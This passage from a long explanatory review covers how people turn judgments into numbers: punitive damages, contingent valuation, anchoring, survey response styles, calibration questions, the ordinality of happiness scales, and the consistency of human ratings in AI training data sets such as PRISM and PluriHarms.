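| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Dollars | 6% | 51% |

The rest of the variance came from people who gave high or low answers to everything, and from noise. Taking logarithms of the dollar awards alone raised the cases' share of the variance from 6 to 42 percent. Logarithms keep a few enormous awards from dominating the results, and they turn a hundredfold difference like the one between jurors A and B into a constant gap, which ranks remove completely. The improvement suggests that people disagreed less about the cases than about how many dollars express a given severity.

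The comparison with ratings is a little unfair, though, because a 7-point scale can't show a hundredfold difference. Someone who would award $50,000 and someone who would award $5 million might both choose 5, which would hide their disagreement even if the second person wanted a much harsher punishment. The researchers found no significant correlation between people's average awards and either their demographic characteristics or the weight they gave to factors such as malice. This makes it more likely that the starting points were arbitrary, but doesn't prove that they were.

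In another experiment, people awarded more money against a large firm than a small one, although the firm's size didn't affect their ratings of outrage or punishment. The larger awards are sensible, since a payment that would hurt a small firm might be trivial for a large one.

To see what this means for trials, the researchers simulated juries of 12 people. The rank correlation between different juries' awards averaged only 0.42, so two juries would often disagree even about which cases deserved more. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes a similar pattern in later experiments with more than 600 mock juries. It also describes two real Alabama juries that heard identical cases against BMW before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other none.

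Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, suggest that jurors might rate how severe the punishment should be and leave the conversion into dollars to a judge or a fixed formula. Exxon, which had an interest in limiting such awards, paid for the research. Other researchers had found that the facts of real cases predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and his co-authors accept this but point out that companies have to pay the dollar amount, not its logarithm.

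### Attitudes or preferences?

Economists value public goods that nobody sells, such as clean lakes or the survival of a rare bird, by asking survey respondents how much they would pay for them. Supporters of this method, called *contingent valuation*, take the answers to reveal economic preferences like those behind ordinary purchases. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the answers express attitudes instead. On their account, a rating, a donation and a sum of money are equally good ways for a person to express how strongly they like or dislike something.

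In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged some of 37 public issues. Average willingness to pay had a rank correlation of 0.76 with ratings of importance, 0.84 with political support, and 0.84 with the satisfaction people expected from contributing. These correlations fit the view that money amounts express attitudes, but they would also fit the view that the amounts express economic preferences, since people presumably prefer to pay for things they find important.

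Answers about different quantities of the same good are more informative. In one survey, separate groups said what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The table shows this and three other results, with the exponent each would imply if payments followed a power law.

| Good | Increase in quantity | Increase in stated payment | Implied exponent |
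|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |
| Risk from chlorinated drinking water | about 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |

Kahneman and colleagues think people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and choose a payment based on how they feel about that image. The number of birds would then hardly matter unless something drew attention to it.

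Kahneman and colleagues summarise several replies from defenders of contingent valuation, including Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and Michael Hanemann. One is that poor survey technique causes such results. Another is that each additional lake or bird is worth less to someone who has already paid for others, because they have less money left and less need for another. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the sums are too small to affect anyone's budget, and that if a few clean lakes satisfied the public's demand, there would be little reason to clean up the rest.

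Carson and others also reported a survey in which people would pay more to repair the damage to four species than to only two of them. The two were obscure fish, and the other two were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people may have offered more because they cared more about those birds than about the fish, rather than because more species were on the list.

Hanemann's argument about voting is stronger. Many surveys ask whether respondents would vote for a measure that would cost their household a stated amount. This is a realistic task, and the answers have often predicted real votes fairly well. Kahneman and colleagues accept this, but only for votes with the same wording and context as the survey. Even if a survey accurately predicts how people will vote on a $50 charge, that doesn't show they had a maximum price in mind before anyone mentioned $50.

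The amount mentioned in a question can also affect the amount people give as an answer. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people were asked whether they would pay a particular sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, and then how much they would pay. The average offer was $20.30 when the first question mentioned $5, and $143.12 when it mentioned $400.

### An arbitrary number and orderly prices

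A respondent might reasonably take $400 as a hint about what the programme costs. Ariely and colleagues ruled out such hints by using social security numbers. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The offers were real, since a random draw determined whether one of a student's answers would lead to a purchase.

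| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of social security digits | Average price, highest fifth | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |

Students in the highest fifth gave prices at least three times as high as those in the lowest fifth, but both groups priced the rare wine about 35 percent above the average one. More than 95 percent of the students priced the rare wine higher. The digits seem to have worked much like a modulus, setting the level of the prices with little effect on their proportions.

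Ariely and colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness* and also found it with an experience that has no market price. People heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. The ratios between the prices for different durations were about the same in both groups, and the gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

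In a version with longer noises, people who started with a 100-second noise asked for $3.78 for it, while people who started with 600 seconds then asked for only $3.65 for 300 seconds. The second group asked for less money for a noise three times as long, even though both groups asked for more money for longer noises. The social security digits that people had considered beforehand didn't affect how annoying they later ranked the noise among events such as missing a bus. This suggests that the digits changed how much money people asked for but not how annoying they found the noise.

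The relative prices were less stable when people bid against one another in an auction for the noises. The price of a 60-second noise was 2.8 times that of a 10-second one in the groups that had considered a low price, and 4.5 times in the groups that had considered a high price. Both kinds of group asked for more money for longer noises, so the order of the prices was more stable than their ratios.

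Even the order of the amounts can change when the things people judge are less alike. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 114 people set punitive damages for a business fraud, for an injury to a child caused by a faulty safety cap, or for both. People who judged only one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. People who judged both gave a median of $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. The fraud victims had already received $10 million in compensation, compared with $500,000 for the child, which may have influenced people who saw only one case. One person's answers can therefore be good evidence of how they rank options they have compared directly, even if the amounts are arbitrary. Amounts from people who each saw a different option are much weaker evidence of how anyone would rank them.

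### Smaller shifts in later experiments

Later researchers have had mixed success reproducing the effect of arbitrary numbers. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the experiment with similar products in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) investigated why the first two teams had such different results. The table shows the correlations between the arbitrary number and the price across the six products in each experiment.

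| Experiment | Participants | Task | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Buying | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, first | 79 | Selling | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, second | 78 | Buying | Near zero |
| Yoon and colleagues, first | 116 | Buying | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second | 82 | Buying | 0.13 to 0.46 |

In the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, each extra dollar in the arbitrary number raised the average price by 19 cents. It made no significant difference whether the number came from a social security number or a shuffled deck, or whether people took part in class or in a laboratory. These comparisons had only 22 to 40 people per condition, so they could have missed moderate differences.

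Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, ran a larger test with 316 people. Participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, so they could see that the price was random. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. People who had rolled high numbers asked for only 4 to 7 percent more than people who had rolled low ones, depending on how the researchers divided the groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by an estimated 2 cents, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 10 cents to a rise of 14 cents.

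Maniadis, Tufano and List also repeated the experiment with unpleasant noises, with less success. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the original effect was 0.94 standard deviations and the new one 0.26, but the new estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as 0.64 or zero.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the first number and the price. The average was 0.21 for openly random numbers, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variance in prices. It was 0.42 for numbers with some relevance, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid. Some of that larger effect may be reasonable, because another buyer's price can be useful information. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so an arbitrary number probably shifts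 prices in some settings, but the threefold differences reported in 2003 look exceptional.

These results don't show that people have a precise price in mind for each product. Most people know roughly what a bottle of wine costs, and this shared reference can weaken the effect of an arbitrary number. Punitive damages and rare birds have no shop price, so the failed replications with wine and keyboards are weak evidence about whether people start from arbitrary amounts when valuing them.

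### What real payment changes

It costs people nothing to overstate how much they would pay if nobody collects the money. The difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is called hypothetical bias, and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* is a meta-analysis of 77 studies of it. According to Kahneman and colleagues, comparisons with real behaviour show that hypothetical answers are substantially too high. Researchers could correct the amounts by dividing if everyone overstated what they would pay for every good by the same factor. But if people exaggerate more for a good cause than for a keyboard, the order of the two could also be wrong.

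To discourage exaggeration, many experimenters use a procedure named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The buyer writes down a maximum price, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the random price is no higher than the buyer's maximum, the buyer gets the product and pays the random price. If a bottle is worth $20 to someone, their best strategy is to write $20. If they write $12 and the random price is $15, they miss the chance to buy the bottle for $5 less than it is worth to them. If they write $30 and the random price is $25, they pay $5 more than it is worth to them.

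This procedure gives people a reason to say honestly what something is worth to them, but it doesn't help them work that out. In a study by Ariely and colleagues, students faced real purchases under this procedure, and the prices they gave were still correlated with their social security numbers.

Payment may weaken the influence of such cues. In the studies that Li and colleagues combined, the average correlation was 0.31 without payment, 0.24 when a decision had only some chance of counting, and 0.16 when every participant made at least one decision for real money. But payment had no clear effect once they allowed for other differences between the studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, finds evidence that the effects are weaker or absent when people have incentives.

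Trading can also bring people's prices closer together. After Ioannidis and colleagues let their participants buy and sell the wine, the prices people would accept varied less within each trading group. The same happened in Ariely and colleagues' auctions for unpleasant noises, but each group's prices settled near a level that depended on the price it had first considered. Groups that had first considered $1 received an average of 59 cents per noise, while those that had first considered 10 cents received 8 cents. Someone who saw only one of these groups might have taken the bidders' growing agreement as a sign that they had found the right price.

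## Response styles and behaviour in survey ratings

Most surveys give people a fixed scale, but respondents can still use it differently. Someone with an *extreme* response style often picks the ends, someone with a *midpoint* style often picks the middle, and someone with an *agreeing* style tends to agree with any statement. Barrington-Leigh (2024) describes a related habit of using only a few prominent values on a life-satisfaction scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Education predicts who does this, and ignoring the habit can make education seem to barely improve life satisfaction, or even to reduce it.

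### Counting answers to unrelated questions

Researchers can detect an agreeing style by asking about opposite statements. A person who agrees that they like buying new products and also agrees that they don't is probably not reporting an opinion. But Weijters (2006), in *Response Styles in Consumer Research*, found that people's answers to a statement depend on which related statements are in the questionnaire, and that this influence differs for reversed statements. Weijters therefore drew statements at random from handbooks of published survey scales and counted how often each person used each part of the scale. A person who answers 1 or 7 to six of 20 unrelated statements on a 7-point scale has an extreme score of 0.30.

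In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer reviewed the evidence and concluded that response styles were a myth. Giving people the same statements twice can't establish a style, because they may hold the same opinions both times. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The stability of individual response styles*, avoided this problem by giving people two online questionnaires a year apart with no statements in common. They concluded that styles have an important stable component. The 2006 dissertation gives detailed figures for a study with the same design, in which 604 Belgians answered 52 statements and then, a year later, 112 new ones.

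| Style | Each person's score | Average score, first year | Share of differences that lasted | Share of lasting differences explained by age, education and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Share of answers that were 1 or 7 | 0.22 | 58% | 9.5% |
| Midpoint | Share of answers that were 4 | 0.19 | 57% | 6.7% |
| Agreeing | Average points per answer: 3 for a 7, 2 for a 6, 1 for a 5 | 0.87 | 49% | 6.1% |
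| Disagreeing | Average points per answer: 3 for a 1, 2 for a 2, 1 for a 3 | 0.59 | 44% | 2.3% |

The shares that lasted exclude random error, so the 58 percent for extreme answers means that people's scores in the two years, with that error removed, correlated at roughly 0.58. Even after allowing for age, education and sex, the lasting part of this style had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 12. The average person chose an end of the scale for 22 percent of statements, so someone one standard deviation higher would do so for about 33 percent. Fewer than half of the people whom Weijters contacted again gave usable answers, but people's response styles in the first year didn't predict who came back.

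Response styles also seem to last much longer than a year. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used random sets of items from a German panel study and found that a lasting tendency explained, on average, 49 to 59 percent of the variance in people's extreme and agreeing styles. These figures are about as high as the one-year figures from Belgium. The studies differ in many ways, but the similarity suggests that people's styles vary between occasions around a level that changes little over time.

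*The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires* found that response styles are largely but not completely consistent from the beginning of a questionnaire to the end, and that neighbouring parts resemble each other more than they would if styles were constant. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, report that people agree more under extra mental load, and that new answer formats intended to reduce response styles have sometimes increased them.

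Because the extreme score counts answers to unrelated statements, an opinion on one topic can't explain it. But someone who feels strongly about most things will also choose the ends of the scale more often, so their score would partly reflect what they feel. The agreeing and disagreeing scores are also hard to separate from extremity. They correlated at 0.51 in the first year, although one might expect people who agree a lot to disagree less. This is probably partly because the scoring gives the most points to answers at the ends of the scale.

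### More reliable and less valid

Suppose a rating is the sum of a person's lasting value V, a lasting style s and an error e that is new each time:

R = V + s + e

If the three parts are unrelated, the retest correlation is

(var V + var s) / (var V + var s + var e)

and the correlation between the rating and the value is

√(var V / (var V + var s + var e))

Suppose V and e each have a variance of 4 and everyone has the same style, so s has a variance of 0. The retest correlation is 4/8, or 0.50, and the rating correlates 0.71 with the value. If people also differ in style, with a variance of 4, the retest correlation rises to 8/12, or 0.67, but the correlation with the value falls to 0.58. Differences in style therefore make ratings more consistent but a worse measure of what people value, even if the retest comes too late for people to remember their first answers.

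A shared style also creates correlations between unrelated questions. In this example, ratings on two such questions would correlate at 4/12, or 0.33, if both included the same style term s.

### Giving everyone the same cases to rate

Researchers could subtract each person's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings. But like the conversion of the Dutch steelworkers' answers, this may remove real differences between people along with their response styles. To separate the two, researchers need people to rate something that is the same for everyone.

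An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary person, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their own health 6 out of 10. They then read a vignette about a woman who sleeps well but has back pain every afternoon. Anna rates the woman's health 5 and Ben rates it 8. Anna has placed herself above the woman and Ben has placed himself below her, so Anna is probably healthier than Ben, even though they gave themselves the same rating.

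This conclusion holds only if Anna and Ben imagine the woman in the same way and judge her by the standards they apply to themselves. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, discuss objections from the economist Angus Deaton and others. People may fill in missing details from their own lives, for example, or differ in how much they sympathise with the woman. Deaton also pointed out that the second requirement can be tested, because someone whose situation matches the vignette should give themselves and the woman the same rating.

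Benjamin and colleagues extended the idea to *calibration questions*, which need not describe a person. They asked people to rate nine vignettes, as well as how dark three circles were, how curvy three lines were and how large three regions of a fictional continent were. People answered on the same 0-to-100 slider they used for questions about their own well-being. The main sample was 3,358 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

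The method describes each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a *shift* and a *stretch*. If w is the rating that the average respondent would give to something, and errors are left out, a person's own rating is

R = 60 + shift + stretch × (w − 60)

Benjamin and colleagues found that shift and stretch were unrelated across people at 60 on the scale. Shift is how far a person's ratings are above or below the average respondent's at that point, and stretch is how widely the person's ratings spread around it.

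| | Anna's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Circle that the average respondent rates 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Circle that the average respondent rates 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Circle that the average respondent rates 70 | 65 | 85 |
| Own life satisfaction | 70 | 85 |
| Own life satisfaction, converted to the average respondent's scale | 80 | 70 |

When the average rating rises by 20, Anna's rises by 10 and Ben's by 30, so their stretches are 0.5 and 1.5. At an average rating of 60, Anna would answer 60 and Ben 70, so their shifts are 0 and 10. Solving the equation for w gives 60 + (70 − 60)/0.5 = 80 for Anna and 60 + (85 − 60 − 10)/1.5 = 70 for Ben. Anna seems more satisfied than Ben, even though her raw rating was 70 and his was 85.

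Differences this large are plausible. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points and that 95 percent of stretches were between 0.4 and 1.6.

Benjamin and colleagues don't recommend converting individual ratings this way, because people answer the calibration questions with a lot of random error. Even with 18 questions, the typical standard error of a person's stretch was 0.27. Anna's converted satisfaction would be 73 if her true stretch were 0.77 instead of 0.5, and 103, which is off the scale, if it were 0.23. They therefore use the calibration questions to correct averages, variances and relationships across many people.

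### How the assumptions have fared

The correction requires that one person's ratings are a linear function of another's and that everyone perceives the calibration questions in the same way. It also requires that people use the scale the same way when they rate their well-being as when they answer the calibration questions, and that the remaining errors are independent.

The assumption of straight lines has held up well. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average ratings against another's, the points for the 18 questions lay close to a straight line. Individuals' ratings also fitted lines well in a follow-up survey with many more questions. It is plausible that people perceive the circles the same way, though some have brighter screens than others.

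Whether people use the scale in the same way for circles and for their own lives is less certain. People who gave high ratings to the visual questions also tended to rate their own well-being highly, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for vignettes. The correlation may be higher for vignettes because they better capture how people use the scale for well-being, or because people project their own circumstances onto them. These correlations barely changed when respondents were asked to rate other people's lives instead of imagining themselves in the situation. In the follow-up survey of 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all topics. A correction based on this general habit therefore misses much of what is specific to a topic.

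People differ in how widely they spread their ratings (stretch) and how high they place them (shift). When 2,472 people answered the same 18 questions again after a median of seven weeks, an estimated 89 percent of the variance in stretch had persisted (95 percent interval 83 to 94), compared with 55 percent of the variance in shift (51 to 60). Stretch seems to be a lasting habit, while shift depends more on the occasion. Economists often try to remove differences in scale use by comparing each person with their own average over several years, but this removes only the lasting part of shift and leaves stretch in place.

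As a further test, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. For each standard deviation increase in height, the raw ratings rose by 0.49 standard deviations and the corrected ratings by 0.85. For weight, the figures were 0.40 and 0.91. The correction brings the ratings closer to the physical measures, but part of the improvement comes from removing random error, because the researchers divided the corrected ratings by an estimated standard deviation that excludes it. Halving the variance would alone raise 0.49 to 0.69. For the well-being ratings, the variance fell by more than half, and about four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error rather than differences in scale use.

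The correction had little effect on how life satisfaction related to income, marriage or religion. It mattered more for a question about not feeling anxious. Average answers to that question were near 55, and demographic groups differed more in how they used the scale around that level than around 70, the typical level for life satisfaction.

Kaiser (2026), commenting on the method, calls the modest effect on such relationships good news for the field if it holds broadly, but asks whether it would hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys. In a review for The Unjournal, Alberto Prati points out that large surveys have room for only two or three calibration questions, and that nobody yet knows how well the correction works with so few. He suspects that the cost of extra questions is one reason survey organisations have used vignettes so little in 20 years.

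### Ratings and what people do next

The strongest argument for using raw ratings is that they predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health in one year predicted whether they would leave the job, move, separate or go to hospital by the next.

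For each outcome, they compared a model containing one satisfaction rating with a model containing a set of economic and social facts, such as income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table shows R², the share of variation in the outcome each model accounted for.

| Outcome | Germany: observations; R² with rating, with social facts | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
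| Leaving a job | 274,618; 0.103, 0.090 | 48,698; 0.044, 0.020 | 141,350; 0.200, 0.186 |
| Moving home | 279,509; 0.091, 0.089 | 110,143; 0.177, 0.173 | 231,867; 0.195, 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 137,807; 0.154, 0.151 | 74,115; 0.192, 0.180 | 139,738; 0.193, 0.191 |
| Hospital visit | 420,970; 0.135, 0.132 | 222,384; 0.162, 0.165 | 47,041; 0.127, 0.129 |

The single rating did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, though often by very little. Both models also included age, the survey year and each person's average rate of leaving, which probably account for much of the R² they have in common. Even so, it is impressive that one rating can predict leaving about as well as a long list of facts about someone's life.

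The probability of leaving fell as satisfaction rose, and the graphs were close to straight lines, except for separation in Britain. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had about a 10 percent chance of quitting. Most of the graphs bend a little, but allowing for a curve improved the predictions only slightly. The evidence for a straight line is strongest in the upper part of the scale, where most answers lie.

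Response styles are an unlikely explanation for these results. In their main analyses, Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people were more likely to leave after a year in which their rating was below their own average. Someone who gives everything an 8 out of habit can't produce that pattern. Some people may have rated a job low because they had already decided to quit, but that rating would still reflect their state at the time and not just their habits with numbers.

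The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two further requirements for taking ratings at face value. Each extra point must stand for an equal change in feeling, and each number must mean the same thing for different people and at different times. The fact that ratings predict behaviour doesn't show that they meet either requirement.

A straight line between ratings and quitting would show equal steps only if we knew how quitting depends on the underlying satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction V runs from 0 to 100 and people report its square root, so their ratings R run from 0 to 10. Suppose also that

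chance of quitting = 0.30 − 0.02 × √V

Since the rating R is √V, where V is satisfaction, the chance of quitting is 0.30 − 0.02 × R, a straight line. Yet going from 1 to 2 on the scale takes 3 units of satisfaction, and going from 9 to 10 takes 19. The line is straight because ratings and quitting both follow the square root of satisfaction, so their curves cancel, as can also happen in matches between senses.

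Kaiser and Oswald found similar patterns for different decisions in three countries, which makes such a coincidence less likely. Leaving a partner is much harder than changing jobs, so there is no obvious reason for both decisions to depend on satisfaction through the same curve. The results are some evidence against a strongly bent scale, but a mild bend could easily go unnoticed. They provide almost no evidence that Anna's 7 means the same as Ben's, because the main analyses never compare Anna with Ben.

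### Can a different scale reverse the ranking?

If researchers know only the order of the answers, they may not be able to tell which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose everyone in group A is "pretty happy", while 40 percent of group B are "not too happy" and 60 percent are "very happy". Scoring the three answers 1, 2 and 3 gives group A an average of 2.0 and group B an average of 2.2. Scoring them 1, 2.5 and 3 keeps the order of the answers but gives averages of 2.5 and 2.2, so group A now has the higher average.

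In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) showed that, without further assumptions, the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness are so strict that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. Each answer covers a range of happiness, and the survey doesn't show where in that range a person falls, so two people who answer "very happy" may differ greatly. Bond and Lang stress that this problem remains even if everyone turns happiness into answers in exactly the same way, so correcting for response styles wouldn't solve it.

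Researchers usually assume that happiness H follows a normal distribution in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But the survey answers would fit equally well if true happiness were e^(cH) for some positive c, because this keeps everyone in the same order. The average in each group would then be

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Under the transformation e^(cH), a group's spread affects its average. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Group A is happier on the original scale, but with c = 1 its average becomes e^0.7, or about 2.0, while group B's becomes e^1.125, or about 3.1. When the happier group is also the more varied one, the transformation −e^(−cH) can reverse the ranking instead. The ranking is safe from these transformations only if the two standard deviations are exactly equal.

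Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the U-shaped relationship between age and happiness, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the apparent decline in women's happiness. They could not establish any of them from the order of the answers alone. They had earlier found that assuming a normal or a lognormal distribution of happiness leads to different conclusions about whether men have become happier relative to women.

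The proof shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is plausible. In the example with normal distributions, the ranking reverses when

c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

For the two groups above, c has to exceed 0.32, so each unit on the original scale would have to add about 38 percent more happiness than the unit before it, which is plausible. But if the means were 1 and 0 and the standard deviations were 1 and 1.1, c would have to exceed 9.5, and each unit would have to add about 14,000 times as much happiness as the one before. A large gap between groups with similar spreads is therefore much safer than a small gap between groups with different spreads.

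*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close ratings come to having equal steps, not only whether the steps are exactly equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) tried to answer this with an experiment on how people use scales and a re-analysis of tens of thousands of estimates from more than 80 economics papers. People's use of the scale was close to a straight line, and departures this small rarely changed whether an estimated effect was positive or negative. An early version of the paper found that such departures made tests of statistical significance unreliable, but a later and larger version found the tests mostly robust.

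The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. Suppose an illness lowers people's life satisfaction rating from 8 to 6, and a pay rise lifts it from 4 to 5. The illness is bad and the pay rise good in all three of the following cases, but the ratio of their effects changes. The illness matters twice as much as the pay rise if all the steps on the scale are equal, about three times as much if satisfaction grows as the square of the rating (28 units against 9), and about 1.6 times as much if it grows as the square root.

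Calibration questions can't show whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. They show how one person's ratings translate into another's, but if both people space the steps unequally in the same way, the relationship between their ratings will still be a straight line. Economists who use life-satisfaction ratings to put a price on clean air or on avoiding unemployment divide the effect of pollution or job loss by the effect of income. The resulting price can change considerably with the size of the steps, even if nobody doubts that pollution makes people less satisfied.

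## How consistent are the ratings used to train AI systems

Survey researchers can ask the same people the same question years later, but this is rarely possible with the data used to train AI systems. Typically, a rater sees two chatbot answers, picks the better one and never sees either again. Many data sets also don't record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main gaps in existing data. Without rater identities, two conflicting labels could come from two people who disagree or from one person who changed their mind, and if items are never repeated, there are no two labels to compare.

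### Two data sets with identifiable raters

PRISM contains 68,371 scored answers from a project with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Most participants held six conversations with chatbots on subjects they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each further message, and the participant scored those too.

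Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own views. They chose a slider partly because it lets people show how strongly they prefer an answer. But they warned that scoring answers is harder than choosing between them, which adds noise, and that scores are less comparable between people.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides a second data set, in which 100 Americans each rated how harmful the same 150 chatbot prompts were, from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children. A language model had written 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 starting prompts. The researchers selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of that range, with no more than two from any starting prompt.

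PRISM and PluriHarms were not designed to measure consistency. Some people in PRISM happened to score the same answer to the same message more than once. PluriHarms repeats no prompts, but some are similar.

### How often scores conflict

Ghafouri and colleagues searched both data sets for similar items that the same person had rated. They compared prompts using a program that represents each text as a list of numbers. Prompts had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

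| Data set | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 |

A rater with stable values will sometimes give two scores that differ by 15 points or more, because nobody places a slider exactly. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 8.3 × √2, or 11.7. About 20 percent of pairs will then differ by 15 points or more, as in PRISM. But those pairs would differ by only about 20 points on average, compared with 35 in the 44 PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely. Small random errors could therefore explain how often scores conflict, but not the largest differences.

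The two PRISM percentages are hard to reconcile, although they can differ because one counts pairs and the other counts people. If two raters have only one pair each, both inconsistent, and a third has one inconsistent pair among 20, the overall rate is 3 in 22, or 14 percent, while the median rater's rate is 100 percent. But counting differently doesn't explain the mean difference of 23.7 points. If the 547 consistent pairs differed by 7 points on average, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by an average of about 91 points.

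The median and the mean probably come from a much larger set of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 PRISM pairs with a prompt similarity of at least 0.9, of which 54.9 percent were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4 percent. This larger set probably includes many different answers to the same prompt, since people scored several answers to every message, and different answers should get different scores. The inconsistency rate also stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar, as one would expect if the answers caused most of the differences in scores.

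Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar items. The evidence for this is weak, and 19.9 percent is the better estimate. Even that figure includes some pairs in which the answers differed, since only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

In PluriHarms, all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. Raters scored the second 23 points higher on average, which suggests they noticed the difference. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons are of this kind, with a large difference in the direction the researchers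 expected. Some of the similar prompts may be versions that the language model wrote to differ in harm.

A stricter count includes only differences above 30 points between equivalent prompts and differences above 15 points in the wrong direction. This leaves 78 of the 673 pairs, or 11.6 percent.

In the most extreme of these cases, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control system while ignoring its alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown. The group's average scores were 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have affected the group too. A score of 0 is hard to defend when the request includes disabling the shutdown, even though someone might see raising a reactor's output as an ordinary aim. The rater may have misread the prompt or moved the slider by mistake.

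Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate two pairs of equivalent prompts, and the average scores for the two wordings differed by nearly 18 points. The survey was very small, and this result is hard to reconcile with their statement that only about 13 percent of participants changed a score by 15 points or more.

### Sorting the conflicting scores

To rule out real differences between answers, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. They sorted these pairs into four categories.

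| Category | Explanation of the conflicting scores | Cases | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment from whatever comes to mind | 14 | 33.1 |
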